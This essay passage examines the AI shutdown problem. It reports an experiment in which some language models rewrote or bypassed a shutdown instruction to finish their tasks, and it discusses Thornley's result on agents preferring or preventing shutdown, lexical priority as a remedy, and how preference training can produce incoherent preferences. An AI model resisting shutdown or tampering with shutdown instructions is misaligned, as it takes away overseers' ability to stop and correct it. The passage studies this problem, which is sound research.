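Fourie also warns that a machine's resistance to being switched off need not mean it has formed a goal of its own. If somebody gives it a long task, it may resist because it has to stay on to complete the task. Fourie adds that such behaviour can also arise when training, users' requests and the machine's surroundings combine in ways that nobody planned. If a goal arose this way, neither the designers nor the machine would have chosen it.

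### Language models and conflicting instructions

The shutdown problem has a real counterpart in language models. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, given here in slightly simplified form. A model has three tasks and, during the first, receives a warning that it will be shut down when it begins the second. Some models allowed the shutdown, but others, sometimes including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction and kept working.

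The experimenters also varied where they put an instruction to allow shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's prompt. One would expect the reverse, because a system prompt usually contains a developer's standing instructions and is supposed to take precedence over a user's messages.

This is evidence about how models handle conflicting instructions, and it suggests that their priorities can differ from the ones their developers intended. It is much weaker evidence about the source of their goals, because people had told the models both to finish the tasks and to let themselves be shut down, so the models were following an outside instruction either way. The result also doesn't show that the models were irrational, since an agent that cared more about finishing would have reason to avoid the shutdown.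 To find a fault in its reasoning, researchers would need to know how it ranked the two outcomes and whether it ranked them consistently across many choices.

Benavoli and colleagues think that an agent that reliably accepts shutdown would need an unusual set of preferences. They draw on a result by Thornley, who showed that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer that its shutdown button be pressed, and try to cause this, or prefer that it not be pressed, and try to prevent it. Penalising disobedience isn't enough to solve the problem. A robot that loses 100 points for ignoring a shutdown instruction will still ignore it to make a delivery worth 150.

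Their solution is to give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, just as words in a dictionary are sorted by their first letter before their second. The robot first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers deliveries only to break ties, so no number of deliveries can outweigh disobedience. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that developers could rank system prompts above users' prompts in the same way.

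Such a robot breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Suppose its best outcome is to obey and deliver a parcel, its middle one is to obey and deliver nothing, and its worst is to disobey. The axiom requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. But the robot would prefer the middle outcome to any gamble with even a tiny risk of disobedience, so no such gamble exists. Benavoli and colleagues also want machines to cope with incomplete preferences, which violate the completeness axiom.

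This may not make the robot irrational. Many ethical theories contain absolute priorities, and the passenger who lowers the blind doesn't seem unreasonable for treating her neighbour's request as a limit on her own enjoyment. The practical objection is stronger. If entering a tunnel created a one-in-a-million chance of missing a shutdown message, a robot that gave absolute priority to the probability of obeying would refuse every delivery on the other side. To prevent this, its makers would have to decide how small a risk must be for the robot to ignore it. With or without such a threshold, the robot's strange preferences result from the priority its makers chose. A person who gave one of her own principles the same absolute priority would face the same problem.

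In a common method of training language models, described by Benavoli and colleagues, a model produces two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. By the test of origin, the resulting preferences come from outside the language model.

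This history could also explain some incoherence in a model's preferences. The people who compare the answers usually have to pick one, even if they find the two impossible to compare, so their choices may conflict. A model trained on those choices could end up with conflicting preferences, much as the robot with three owners ended up with circular preferences from their votes. If so, the remedy would be to let people say that they can't choose, and the model wouldn't need to form any preferences of its own.
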